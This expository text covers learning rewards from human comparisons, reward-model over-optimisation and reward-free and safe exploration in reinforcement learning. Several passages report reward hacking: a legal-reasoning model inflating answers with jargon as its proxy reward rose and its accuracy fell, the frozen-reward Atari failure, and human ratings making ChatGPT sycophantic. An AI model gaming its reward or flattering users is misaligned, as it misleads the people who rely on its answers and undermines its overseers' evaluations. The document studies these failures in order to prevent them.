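Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors read one or two sentences about a task, then compared clips lasting one or two seconds, taking three to five seconds per answer. The agent never received the real reward, which the researchers used only to score the results.

With 700 human comparisons per robot task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the real reward. On one task, human answers worked better than answers computed from the real reward, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour a robot that was standing upright, which acted as reward shaping. Results were more mixed on the Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. The agents learned a good deal in most games, but in Qbert they never passed the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. Each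 result with human answers comes from a single training run.

The method is most useful where no reward exists. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips using 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. They estimated that each Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, so human time no longer cost far more than computing. They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. On the robot tasks, a model fitted to comparisons also worked much better than one fitted to numerical scores.

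### Is judging really easier?

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed extending this approach to much harder tasks. Its stated assumptions are that a program can learn people's intentions accurately enough from data and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

The second assumption is that judging behaviour is easier than producing it. The case that judging is also easier than writing a reward function rests on the first assumption: people readily recognise what others want, and some of those wishes may have no short, exact definition. For example, most people can recognise a backflip, but it is hard to perform one or to write a reward function for it.

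Leike and colleagues concede that the answer to a yes-or-no question may be as hard to check as to find, but they reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write. Some outcomes, such as machine code, are too technical for an unaided person to judge, and others, such as the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, have effects that appear too late. For these cases they propose recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help the person to judge. To help someone judge a fantasy novel, one agent might summarise the plot and another check the grammar. They leave open whether the agents' mistakes would grow or shrink as each agent helps to train the next.

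Easy judgements can also be wrong. Raters in the BIRD study judged robot arms too favourably when the video hid the point of contact, and ChatGPT users' ratings helped make the model sycophantic.

### A correction becomes a label

When a designer sees her agent misbehave, she can mark the bad clip as worse than another one and let the program refit the reward model, without having to find the faulty line of code.

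This works only if people keep comparing clips throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley indefinitely. The early clips contained little that could have taught the reward model to score this behavior poorly. When people keep comparing clips, they see such a habit soon after it appears.

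The agent still has to be retrained after each correction. In the 2017 system, training continues from the agent's current policy, and the researchers chose learning algorithms that can handle a changing reward. If the person has changed her mind, her old answers contradict her new ones, so someone has to remove the old answers or give them less weight.

Training a new agent on a finished reward model is riskier. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent on it. The predicted score rose while the game score plummeted. McKinney, Duan and colleagues call such cases relearning failures in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, which studies them in small tabular problems and in continuous control. A likely cause is that people corrected the reward model only on behaviour that the original agent tried. A designer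 may therefore be unable to reuse a reward model that worked for the agent it was trained with.

### Different rewards behind the same answers

Even unlimited comparisons may fit several reward functions. Suppose a person ranks a safe arrival above staying parked and staying parked above a crash. Rewards of 10, 0 and −50 fit her answers, and so do 10, 0 and −200. If a drive has a 10% risk of crashing, its expected reward is 9 − 5 = 4 with the first set, so the car sets out, but 9 − 20 = −11 with the second, so the car stays parked.

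Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what each source of data leaves undetermined, even with unlimited data, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). Perfectly consistent comparisons reveal only the order of the outcomes, as in the driving example. Inconsistent answers can reveal more if the mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, though real people's mistakes are unlikely to. Under the formula, preferring A to B 73% of the time means a reward gap of 1, and 88% means a gap of 2. Comparisons between all possible clips, down to single steps, then determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment. Comparisons between whole episodes leave potential-based shaping undetermined, but this doesn't change the best policy.

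One remedy is to ask about risk directly. If the person says whether she would accept a 10% chance of a crash, she rules out one of the two rewards above. Skalse and colleagues show that enough choices between such gambles determine the reward except for its scale, harmless shaping and the value of events that cannot occur.

Often this ambiguity does no harm. Most sources of data are good enough for finding an optimal policy in the same environment, though perfectly consistent comparisons are an exception when outcomes involve chance. The ambiguity matters more if the dynamics change. For example, if a step leads left or right with equal probability, rewards of +10 for left and −10 for right have the same average as 0 for both, so demonstrations can't distinguish them. If the step later always leads left, the first reward function gives 10 and the second gives 0. Comparisons of clips can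 distinguish the two because the person sees where the step led. But they don't determine the reward for anything that could not happen in the training environment, just as the proxy for a map without lava doesn't determine the value of lava.

### Accurate on its data, wrong at the top

A reward model can rank nearly all ordinary behaviour correctly and still lead to a bad policy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt, where the reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature.

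| Answer | How often the untrained model gives it | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

This reward correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different answers drawn from the untrained model, and its correlation with true quality is about 0.88. But the rare third answer has the highest reward and the lowest quality, so a policy that fully maximises the reward always gives that answer.

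Milder optimisation helps at first. A simple method is best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With the numbers above, it gives these averages:

| Answers generated | Reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 0.635 | 0.537 |

With four sampled answers, the gain from picking answer 1 instead of answer 2 outweighs the occasional bad pick. With 64, answer 3 appears at least once 73% of the time, and it is picked whenever it appears.

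Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of people. It labelled comparisons, smaller proxy models learned from them, and the researchers then optimised answers against the proxies while tracking the gold score. They measured optimisation by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the policy's answers have drifted from those of the starting policy. The gold score followed

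$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A larger policy didn't over-optimise more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the start as a smaller one's. Penalising drift had only the same effect as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

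Random error alone need not cause the fall. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score still predicts a higher true reward, though the expected increase is smaller than the increase in the proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler example, a constant error added to every reward, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. The harm comes from errors that favour particular behaviours, like the spurious feature of the third answer.

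### Later results on over-optimisation

Overoptimization also affects training methods that fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality.

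More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on the average gain in true reward from $M$ comparisons when the policy may drift by at most $K$, measured as KL divergence:

$$\text{gain}\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}} .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If every answer were relevant ($p=1$), going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the limit set by the data by only 38%. The formula also suggests that the drift budget $K$ should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

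In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, but growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fitted much worse. The judge was again a large reward model, so nobody has yet confirmed the rule with people. Labels on the agent's new behaviour probably help more than further labels on its old behaviour. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining on updated human feedback slows over-optimisation, but with smaller gains each time.

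In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model on legal reasoning, and its proxy reward rose while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. After training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only four earlier mistakes. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 0.50 to 0.44 to 0.33 across three checkpoints in the first tenth of training, so a developer who waited for a visible peak before stopping would have stopped too late.

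### Measuring agreement with a person's rankings

Training a policy is an expensive way to discover that a reward is wrong. In 2025 Muslimani and colleagues proposed a cheaper check, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories, the reward function ranks the same pairs by their totals, and the coefficient is the Kendall correlation that Booth and colleagues used, here with its correction for ties:

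$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}} .$$

The person's ranking matches the reward's on $P$ pairs and is the opposite on $Q$. Another $X_0$ pairs tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ tie only for the person. The check doesn't require a true reward, and rescaling the reward doesn't affect the result. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect it either, as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

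In the car example, the rewards are 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. The drive with a 10% crash risk has an expected reward of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, while a sensible person would rank it below. The reward function and the person agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Eleven practitioners then chose between pairs of reward functions for the Hungry-Thirsty gridworld, with and without the coefficient. They picked the one that trained better agents 93% of the time with it and 65% without it. They also rated the work as less demanding with it, at 1.96 against 3.19 on a seven-point scale. The "expert" ranking came from the gridworld's count of steps without hunger, so the study didn't test how well the method works when a person makes mistakes in the ranking. It also didn't count the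 time that ranking takes.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave people the harder job of setting eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. One of the researchers judged 148 pairs of videos, and these judgements served as the expert's preferences. Six practitioners saw the trajectory alignment coefficient after each change, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, against 20% for the five practitioners who didn't see it. With so few people, both averages are very uncertain, though the difference was statistically significant. Setting the weights still took many adjustments, 44 per person with the coefficient and 50 without.

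The researchers therefore trained a reward model to maximise the coefficient directly. Since a count of agreements has no useful slope for training, they replaced it with a smooth approximation, Soft-TAC, with the loss

$$1-\mathbb E\big[\,y\tanh\big(\alpha\,(G(\tau_1)-G(\tau_2))\big)\big],$$

where $G$ is a trajectory's total reward, $\alpha$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences, and $y$ is 1 if the person prefers $\tau_1$ and −1 if she prefers $\tau_2$. The curve flattens out for large differences, so a comparison that the model gets badly wrong has little effect on it. This protects the model against a judge's slips, but it can also blunt a genuine correction. In the gridworld comparison above, the person's surprising answer pulled on the gap between the clips with a strength of 0.90 under the Bradley–Terry loss. Under Soft-TAC with $\alpha=1$, the strength would be about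 0.05.

On the lunar lander, agents trained on rewards learned with Soft-TAC succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the Bradley–Terry loss, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents trained on the environment's own reward succeeded every time. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the researchers labelled the faster of two laps as better, Soft-TAC gave progress along the track a weight of 7.0, and the Bradley–Terry loss gave it 0.5. The resulting agents averaged about 271 seconds per lap with Soft-TAC and 278 with the Bradley–Terry loss. Training on 118 further comparisons produced distinctly aggressive and timid drivers. The aggressive drivers left the track more often than agents trained on the game's default reward, but didn't finish significantly higher.

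A high coefficient is reassuring only if the trajectories include the behaviour an optimiser would find. For the three answers in the table above, the coefficient is about 0.85 if the pairs come from the untrained model and −0.33 if each pair of answers counts once. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories that show different kinds of behaviour, such as those of agents partly trained on different rewards. In the gridworld, 12 well-chosen trajectories gave nearly the same ordering of rewards as 1,200.

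### Reward models, rubrics and automatic checks

Developers of language models now combine reward models with automatic checks, such as tests for code, and with written rubrics. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, and another model grades each answer against the list. A reward model covers qualities that are hard to put into words, such as tone. A rubric is easier to revise because a developer can change a sentence without collecting new comparisons. However, she again has to write down what she wants and may leave something out.

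Training on rubrics for too long can also make a model worse on other tests. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions whose score on a separate, harder test peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps. By step 600 that score had fallen, although the rubric score had risen to 72%. When a model was trained on science questions, its score on a separate test dropped 22 points from its peak.

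## How can an agent learn an environment without a reward?

Correcting a reward model or editing a rubric changes what an agent should do, but not the dynamics of its environment. The agent can therefore learn the dynamics before it is given a reward function, an approach called reward-free exploration.

### Two phases

Jin and colleagues divide the problem into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for $K$ episodes and records every state, action and next state, but gets no reward. In the planning phase, it can no longer act in the environment. It receives a reward function and must compute a near-optimal policy from the recorded data. The reward can be anything on the usual scale from 0 to 1, even one chosen to make the agent fail. The aim is to do this with as few episodes as possible.

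A later reward could be anywhere, so the data must cover the whole environment. Acting at random is a poor way to collect such data. In *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020) put an agent in the middle of a chain of 31 states. It could step left or right for 20 steps per episode, and 10% of the time it moved the wrong way. An agent that acted at random never reached either end.

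### An artificial reward for every state and step

Jin and colleagues' algorithm explores on purpose. It goes through these steps:

1. Pick a target, which is a state $s$ and a step $h$. Create an artificial reward that is 1 for being in $s$ at step $h$ and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected total reward is then simply its probability of hitting the target.
2. Train an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on this reward for $N_0$ episodes and keep all the policies it tries. Alter each one so that it picks an action at random when it reaches the target.
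3. Do the same for every other state and step, and put all the policies in one pool.
4. Draw a policy at random from the pool, run it for an episode and record what happens. Repeat this $N$ times.
5. Estimate the dynamics by counting. If the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ 50 times and ended up in $s'$ 20 times, the estimate $\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)$ is 0.4.
6. When a real reward arrives, plan with the estimated dynamics.

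So the agent trains on rewards while it explores, but the algorithm generates them, and they are unrelated to what anyone wants. The last step can use the backward calculation from the Bellman equation or any other planner that finds a nearly optimal policy when the dynamics are known.

A four-by-four Hungry-Thirsty gridworld has 64 states, because the agent can be in any of 16 cells, hungry or not, and thirsty or not. With 200 steps per episode, the algorithm would train on 12,800 artificial rewards, one for each state at each step. For example, one would reward the agent for being hungry and thirsty in the north-west corner at step 57.

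### States that can be ignored

The agent cannot reach some of these targets. In the gridworld, for example, the agent is fed only at the food, so if it starts hungry, 30 of the 64 states never occur. Other states may be possible but too unlikely for the agent ever to collect enough data about them.

Jin and colleagues therefore call a state $\delta$-significant at step $h$ if at least one policy reaches it at that step with probability $\delta$ or more. In their five-state example, the agent starts in $s_0$, chooses between two actions, and moves to another state, where it stays. No action leads to $s_4$. The second action gives the best chance of reaching $s_2$, which is one in a million. If $\delta$ is one in 100,000, then $s_2$ and $s_4$ are insignificant and the other states are significant.

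Ignoring the insignificant states does little harm because no policy reaches them often. With $S$ states in total, the chance of being in an insignificant one at any given step is at most $S\delta$. A wrong prediction there can misjudge the remaining reward by at most $H$, so the total error over $H$ steps is at most $H^2S\delta$. Jin and colleagues set $\delta=\epsilon/(2SH^2)$, which limits this error to $\epsilon/2$. For the gridworld with $\epsilon=2$, the agent can ignore any state that no policy reaches more than once in 2.56 million episodes on average.

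This argument relies on rewards between 0 and 1. A designer might later decide that one rare state is a million times worse than anything else. To fit that state into the 0 to 1 range, she has to shrink ordinary differences to a millionth of their size, and a margin of $\epsilon=2$ is then far too coarse to be useful. She would have had to choose a much smaller $\epsilon$ before exploration began.

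### How well the data cover the rest

Let $\mu_h(s,a)$ be the probability that an episode drawn in step 4 of the algorithm passes through state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and let $P_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the same probability for some policy $\pi$. With $A$ actions, Jin and colleagues prove that with high probability

$$\frac{P_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}\le 2SAH$$

for every policy, every action and every significant state. No policy can go somewhere significant more than $2SAH$ times as often as the data do.

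Each factor in the bound comes from a step of the algorithm. The policies trained for a target reach it, on average, at least half as often as the best possible policy, which gives the 2. They choose their action there at random, which gives the $A$. The algorithm draws from a pool of policies built for $SH$ targets, so each target gets $1/(SH)$ of the episodes, which gives the $SH$.

The first part is the hardest to guarantee. Suppose the best policy reaches a target once in 1,000 episodes. A learner guaranteed only to come within one percentage point of that success rate may never reach the target. Jin and colleagues use EULER, a learner whose error bound shrinks when the best achievable total reward is small, as it is for a target that is hard to reach.

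With six actions, $2SAH$ is 153,600 in the gridworld. If some policy can reach a state and take a given action there in 20% of episodes, the data are guaranteed to include that state and action at least once per 768,000 episodes on average. Actual coverage should be much better than this minimum, because a policy on its way to one target passes through many others.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* contrasts reward-free exploration, where the agent explores in advance to get the coverage it will need, with learning from an existing dataset, such as hospital records. With an existing dataset, the coverage depends on earlier decisions, and the agent can't improve it.

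### Why one dataset serves every reward

Take any policy and any reward, and compare the policy's true value with the value calculated from the estimated dynamics. The reward for each state and action is the same in both calculations, so it cancels, and the difference comes entirely from errors in the dynamics:

$$\hat V^{\pi}-V^{\pi}=\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h}\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P_h(s'\mid s_h,a_h)-P_h(s'\mid s_h,a_h)\big)\,\hat V^{\pi}_{h+1}(s')\Big].$$

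The reward still affects the error through $\hat V_{h+1}^{\pi}$, the estimated value of what comes next, but this value is always between 0 and $H$. If an action has two possible results with a true probability of 0.50 each, and the model gives them 0.52 and 0.48, the error on each visit in the gridworld, where $H=200$, is at most $0.02\times 200=4$, whatever the reward. Jin and colleagues bound the average error in the data for all possible functions with values between 0 and $H$ at once, so the bound holds for any reward chosen later. The coverage guarantee extends this result from the data to every policy, since no policy spends much of its time where there is little data.

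The model's estimate of every policy's value, under every reward, is therefore within $\epsilon$ of the truth. The policy that looks best in the model can be at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the true best, because the model may overestimate the chosen policy's value by up to $\epsilon$ and underestimate the best policy's value by up to $\epsilon$. If the planner finds only an approximately optimal policy in the model, its error adds to this bound.

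People who revise a reward usually do so after seeing what the last one produced, and the guarantee allows for this. It has the form

$$\Pr\big(\text{for every reward } r,\ \text{the policy computed for } r \text{ is near-optimal}\big)\ge 1-p .$$

Whether the dataset is good is settled when exploration ends. With probability at least $1-p$, it is good for every reward at once, including one that somebody designed by studying the data for weak spots. A method that worked with 99% probability for each fixed reward would give a weaker guarantee, because each dataset could fail for a different set of rewards. A designer who keeps adjusting her reward in response to the results might then run into one of them.

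The guarantee for "every reward" covers only rewards that depend on what the agent recorded as its state. If the records don't distinguish lava from dirt, no later reward can penalize lava without also penalizing dirt. It also stops holding if the environment changes.

### Exploring where the model is least certain

Training separately for each target is wasteful. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the algorithm learns about only one state at a time. The algorithm also discards the data from those training runs and estimates the dynamics only from the episodes in step 4.

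Kaufmann and colleagues replaced the long list of targets with a running estimate of how wrong the model could still be. After each episode, their algorithm, RF-UCRL, calculates a bound $E_h(s,a)$ on the error in the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Without discounting, it is

$$E_h(s,a)=\min\Big\{H-h,\ (H-h)\sqrt{\frac{2\beta}{n_h(s,a)}}+\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\max_b E_{h+1}(s',b)\Big\},$$

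where $n_h(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken that action there and $\beta$ is a term that grows slowly with the number of visits. The square root covers what the agent doesn't know about the action itself. The sum covers what it doesn't know about the places the action leads to. No reward and no policy appear in the formula, and the bound holds for all of them at once with high probability.

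In the next episode, the agent always takes the action with the largest $E$, so it goes where its predictions might be most wrong. It stops once the bound at the starting state falls to $\epsilon/2$, because the data are then good enough. The first method instead required the number of episodes to be set in advance.

In 1994, before the idea had its name, Claude-Nicolas Fiechter proposed nearly the same algorithm for finding the best policy under a single reward. Kaufmann and colleagues later fixed a gap in its error bound and showed that it works for all rewards.

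In the chain of 31 states, RF-UCRL reached both ends. Its estimates were nearly as accurate as those of an agent with a simulator that let it try any action in any state. An agent that could see the reward during exploration did better still, because it concentrated on the end of the chain where the reward was. Kaufmann and colleagues did not run the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, because the theory gives that algorithm's settings only up to unknown constants.

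Exploration methods commonly give the agent a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ for an action it has taken $n$ times. RF-Express, the algorithm in Ménard, Domingues and colleagues' *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (2020), uses $1/n$, so the bonus shrinks faster as an action becomes familiar. An action tried 4 times gets 5 times the bonus of one tried 100 times under the usual rule, and 25 times under the new one. The agent therefore turns to neglected actions sooner, which reduces the number of episodes needed in long tasks. This was difficult to prove because the standard argument uses the observed variation in values, and an agent without a reward has no values to observe. Ménard and colleagues used the estimated dynamics instead.

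### Spreading the visits evenly

Another approach is to look for one policy that visits every part of the environment about equally often. In 2018 Elad Hazan and colleagues proposed searching for the policy whose visits have the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Jin and colleagues show that a policy that maximised this kind of objective exactly would cover the environment about as well as their own pool does, but a search finds only an approximate maximum.

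Visits spread evenly over 100 states have an entropy of $\log 100\approx 4.61$. If the agent skips one state and spreads its visits evenly over the other 99, the entropy is $\log 99\approx 4.60$. A search that stops within about 0.01 of the maximum can therefore miss a state entirely, and that state may be where the later reward lies. Jin and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing coverage of all $S$ states requires an error as small as about $1/S$, which takes a great deal of data, though they note that a sharper analysis might show that less is enough.

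Ridel and Cohen use an objective that punishes neglect much more severely, the sum of the logarithms of the visit probabilities, $\sum_{s,a,h}\log\mu_h(s,a)$. As any one probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit. Let $\mu^{\star}$ be the visit probabilities of the policy that maximises the sum. At the maximum, a small shift towards any other policy $\pi$ can't increase it. The slope of $\log\mu$ is $1/\mu$. If $x$ stands for a combination of a state, an action and a step, the condition therefore works out as

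$$\sum_{x}\frac{1}{\mu^{\star}(x)}\big(\mu^{\pi}(x)-\mu^{\star}(x)\big)\le 0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{x}\frac{\mu^{\pi}(x)}{\mu^{\star}(x)}\le SAH .$$

Jin and colleagues allowed each ratio to be as large as $2SAH$. Here all the ratios together come to no more than $SAH$.

The agent can't calculate $\mu^{\star}$ without knowing the dynamics, but it can get close in a single run. Before each episode, Ridel and Cohen's algorithm sets the reward for every state, action and step to

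$$\lambda_h(s,a)=\frac{1}{c+N_h(s,a)},$$

where $N_h(s,a)$ counts the visits so far and $c$ is a constant. With $c=10$, the reward starts at 0.1 and halves after ten visits. Since the reward keeps changing, they use a learner designed for rewards that vary arbitrarily from one episode to the next. The average of the policies it tries becomes the exploration policy, and its coverage matches the ideal up to logarithmic factors, apart from rarely visited places that no policy can reach often. One learner does all the work, so what it finds out about the dynamics on the way to one state also helps it reach the next.

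Ridel and Cohen's algorithm also plans more cautiously. Once it receives the real reward, it subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of each action, with a larger penalty where data are sparse. The final policy therefore avoids actions that look good only because the agent has hardly tried them. The paper is theoretical and contains no experiments.

### When there are too many states to count

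All these methods count visits in a table, which is useless if the agent sees the world through a camera and never meets exactly the same state twice. Linear methods assume that a list of $d$ known features describes each state and action, and that the dynamics have the form

$$P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\phi_h(s,a)\cdot\psi_h(s').$$

The agent then has to cover the possible combinations of features rather than the individual states. It can predict the result of an action it has never tried if that action's features are a mixture of ones it knows well. In the harder low-rank version, the agent also has to learn the features. It picks them from a set of candidates, which the theory assumes includes the right ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward-Free Exploration with General Function Approximation* (2024) is part of a line of work on even more general models.

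These assumptions are easy to violate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* warns that applying the linear guarantees to features taken from an arbitrary neural network can give false confidence. It recommends fitting value functions to some of the data and checking the errors on the rest. If those errors grow as the horizon gets longer, the features are not good enough. Methods built for neural networks mostly lack such guarantees.

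### Exploring without causing harm

An agent that covers every significant state also covers the harmful ones. For a self-driving car, one of the targets in the algorithm of Jin and colleagues would be "in a collision at step 17", and the algorithm would train the car to collide at that step as reliably as possible. A method driven by uncertainty also seeks out collisions, but only for as long as they are unfamiliar. Neither method gives the agent a reason to avoid collisions, because the information that they are bad would normally be in the reward. This would rule out such training on a road, though it may not matter in a simulator.

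Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, reply that an agent without a reward can still have a safety limit. They give it a cost function, which scores harm separately, and require the expected cost of every episode to stay below a limit $\tau$. They also assume that the agent starts with a baseline policy known to stay below the limit by some margin. An agent with no prior information could not avoid every violation, because at first it cannot tell which actions are harmful. Huang and colleagues argue that a baseline is often available in practice, for example a rule-based driving program or a policy copied from human experts.

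SWEET runs the baseline until the model predicts the baseline's cost accurately. It then considers every policy whose predicted cost plus the largest possible prediction error is within the limit, and chooses the one it is most uncertain about. With high probability, no policy it runs exceeds the limit.

Such an agent can still learn about dangerous behaviour, which it might need to know about if someone later sets a different limit. Huang and colleagues make this possible by mixing policies. Suppose a collision costs 1, the limit is 0.10 and the baseline's expected cost is 0.02. A policy that always crashes is far over the limit, but an agent can follow it in 8% of episodes and the baseline in the other 92%, because the expected cost is then $0.08+0.92\times 0.02\approx 0.098$. If the model is accurate for this mixture, it can't be badly wrong about the crashing policy, which makes up 8%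 of the mixture. Its error for that policy is at most $1/0.08=12.5$ times its error for the mixture.

"Zero violations" means only that no policy had an expected cost above the limit, so the agent in the example can still crash in nearly 10% of its episodes. The limit can't be zero, because the baseline has to stay below it by a margin. A very strict limit makes that margin tiny, and the agent then needs far more data, so the title's claim of "nearly no additional" data depends on a comfortable margin. Someone also has to write the cost function before exploration starts, and the agent will explore any hazard that person leaves out, such as lava.

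Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, set a stricter standard. They call a state unsafe if its cost is above a threshold, and they count the excess at every step, so low costs at other steps can't offset it. With a threshold of 0.5, a cost of 0.9 followed by a cost of 0.1 is acceptable on average but counts as a violation of 0.4. The agent doesn't know the costs in advance and has no safe baseline, but it gets a noisy cost signal in each state it visits.

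An agent has to look ahead to avoid unsafe states, because a car can still be on clear road when it is already too late to brake. The algorithm therefore works backwards from the last step. It marks a state as potentially unsafe if every action there might lead to a state it has already marked. It then explores the most uncertain of the actions that avoid marked states.

However, the agent starts by treating everything as safe and learns about dangers by running into them. Xiong and colleagues say that zero violation is impossible under these conditions. They prove that the total violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average per step falls towards zero. In their experiments, the policies computed after exploration also had almost no violations, unlike those from RF-UCRL, which ignores safety. These results are somewhat reassuring if a violation means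 bumping into a wall, but not if the first one could kill somebody.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, October 2026) handles unknown costs without violating the cost limit. It again assumes a known safe policy, but it leaves less of the reward open because the agent observes its rewards for a fixed list of objectives, such as speed and energy use. People decide only afterwards how to balance those objectives. To explore, the agent switches at random between the safe policy and a more adventurous one. If the limit on expected cost at a single step is 0.10 and the safe policy costs 0.02, an agent with no data follows the safe policy with probability $0.90/0.98$, or about 92%, and otherwise acts at random. The expected cost then stays within the limit even if acting at random always incurs the full cost of 1.

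If nobody can supply a safe policy, the agent first spends some episodes finding one. It may break the limit during that time, but the total violation stays below a constant however long it explores afterwards. This bound is better than the one from Xiong and colleagues, but it applies to a weaker requirement. Even the step-by-step version of the requirement limits only the expected cost at each step, so a policy can meet it and still occasionally cause a disaster.

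An agent can also learn about dangers in a setting where unsafe actions do little harm. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train an agent called the guide in a controlled setting such as a laboratory, where it may act unsafely and gets a safety signal but no reward. A second agent, the student, then learns the real task, where safety violations are not allowed, and the guide helps keep its behaviour safe. The student imitates the guide while its own policy is unreliable and relies on it less as training goes on. In their experiments, students with a guide learned the task faster. The guide can only help the student avoid dangers that were present in the controlled setting.

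## How much more data does this take, and when is it worth it?

An agent needs more data to prepare for every reward than for one, because it has to learn about states that it could ignore under most rewards. The usual measure of how much data it needs is sample complexity, the number of episodes required to reach a stated accuracy. Sample complexity depends on the number of states $S$, the number of actions $A$, the horizon $H$, the margin $\epsilon$, and what the agent or its designer knows about the reward beforehand.

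### Three cases

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The example has 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps per episode and a margin of 0.2, which is 1% of the highest possible total reward.

| What the data must serve | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One known reward | $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ | 80 million |
| A reward from a limited set fixed in advance | $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ | 80 million |
| Any reward at all | $S^2AH^3/\epsilon^2$ | 8 billion |

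In the middle case, reward-agnostic exploration, the agent explores without seeing rewards, but the later reward comes from a set fixed beforehand. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that, for small enough $\epsilon$, this takes no more episodes than learning with a single known reward, up to logarithmic factors.

Hiding the reward adds little to the data an agent needs in the worst case, because even an agent that knows its reward doesn't know which actions lead to it and has to explore nearly everywhere. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) took an existing algorithm for a single reward and set the reward to zero, leaving only its bonus for unfamiliar actions. The bound on the data needed for one task stayed the same. For $N$ tasks it grew by a factor of about $\log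 N$, whereas learning each task separately would multiply it by $N$.

These figures show how the amount of data scales, but they don't predict how much an agent will need in practice. Doubling the number of states doubles the first two figures and quadruples the third. For the four-by-four Hungry-Thirsty gridworld with a margin of two steps, the formula for one known reward gives 768 million episodes, yet Booth and colleagues' agents learned to feed themselves there within 5,000.

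### Where the extra factor comes from

Suppose an action leads to each of 100 states with a probability of 1%, and the agent has tried it 2,500 times. If the designer decided beforehand that 50 of those states are worth 1 and the rest 0, the agent can estimate the action's average reward to within about 0.01. But if the reward gives 1 to exactly the states that turned up more than the expected 25 times, and 0 to the rest, the small errors in their frequencies add up instead of partly cancelling, and the estimate is off by about 0.08. Reducing that error to 0.01 takes 64 times as many tries. With 400 possible next states it would take 256 times as many, because the factor grows in proportion to the number of states, $S$.

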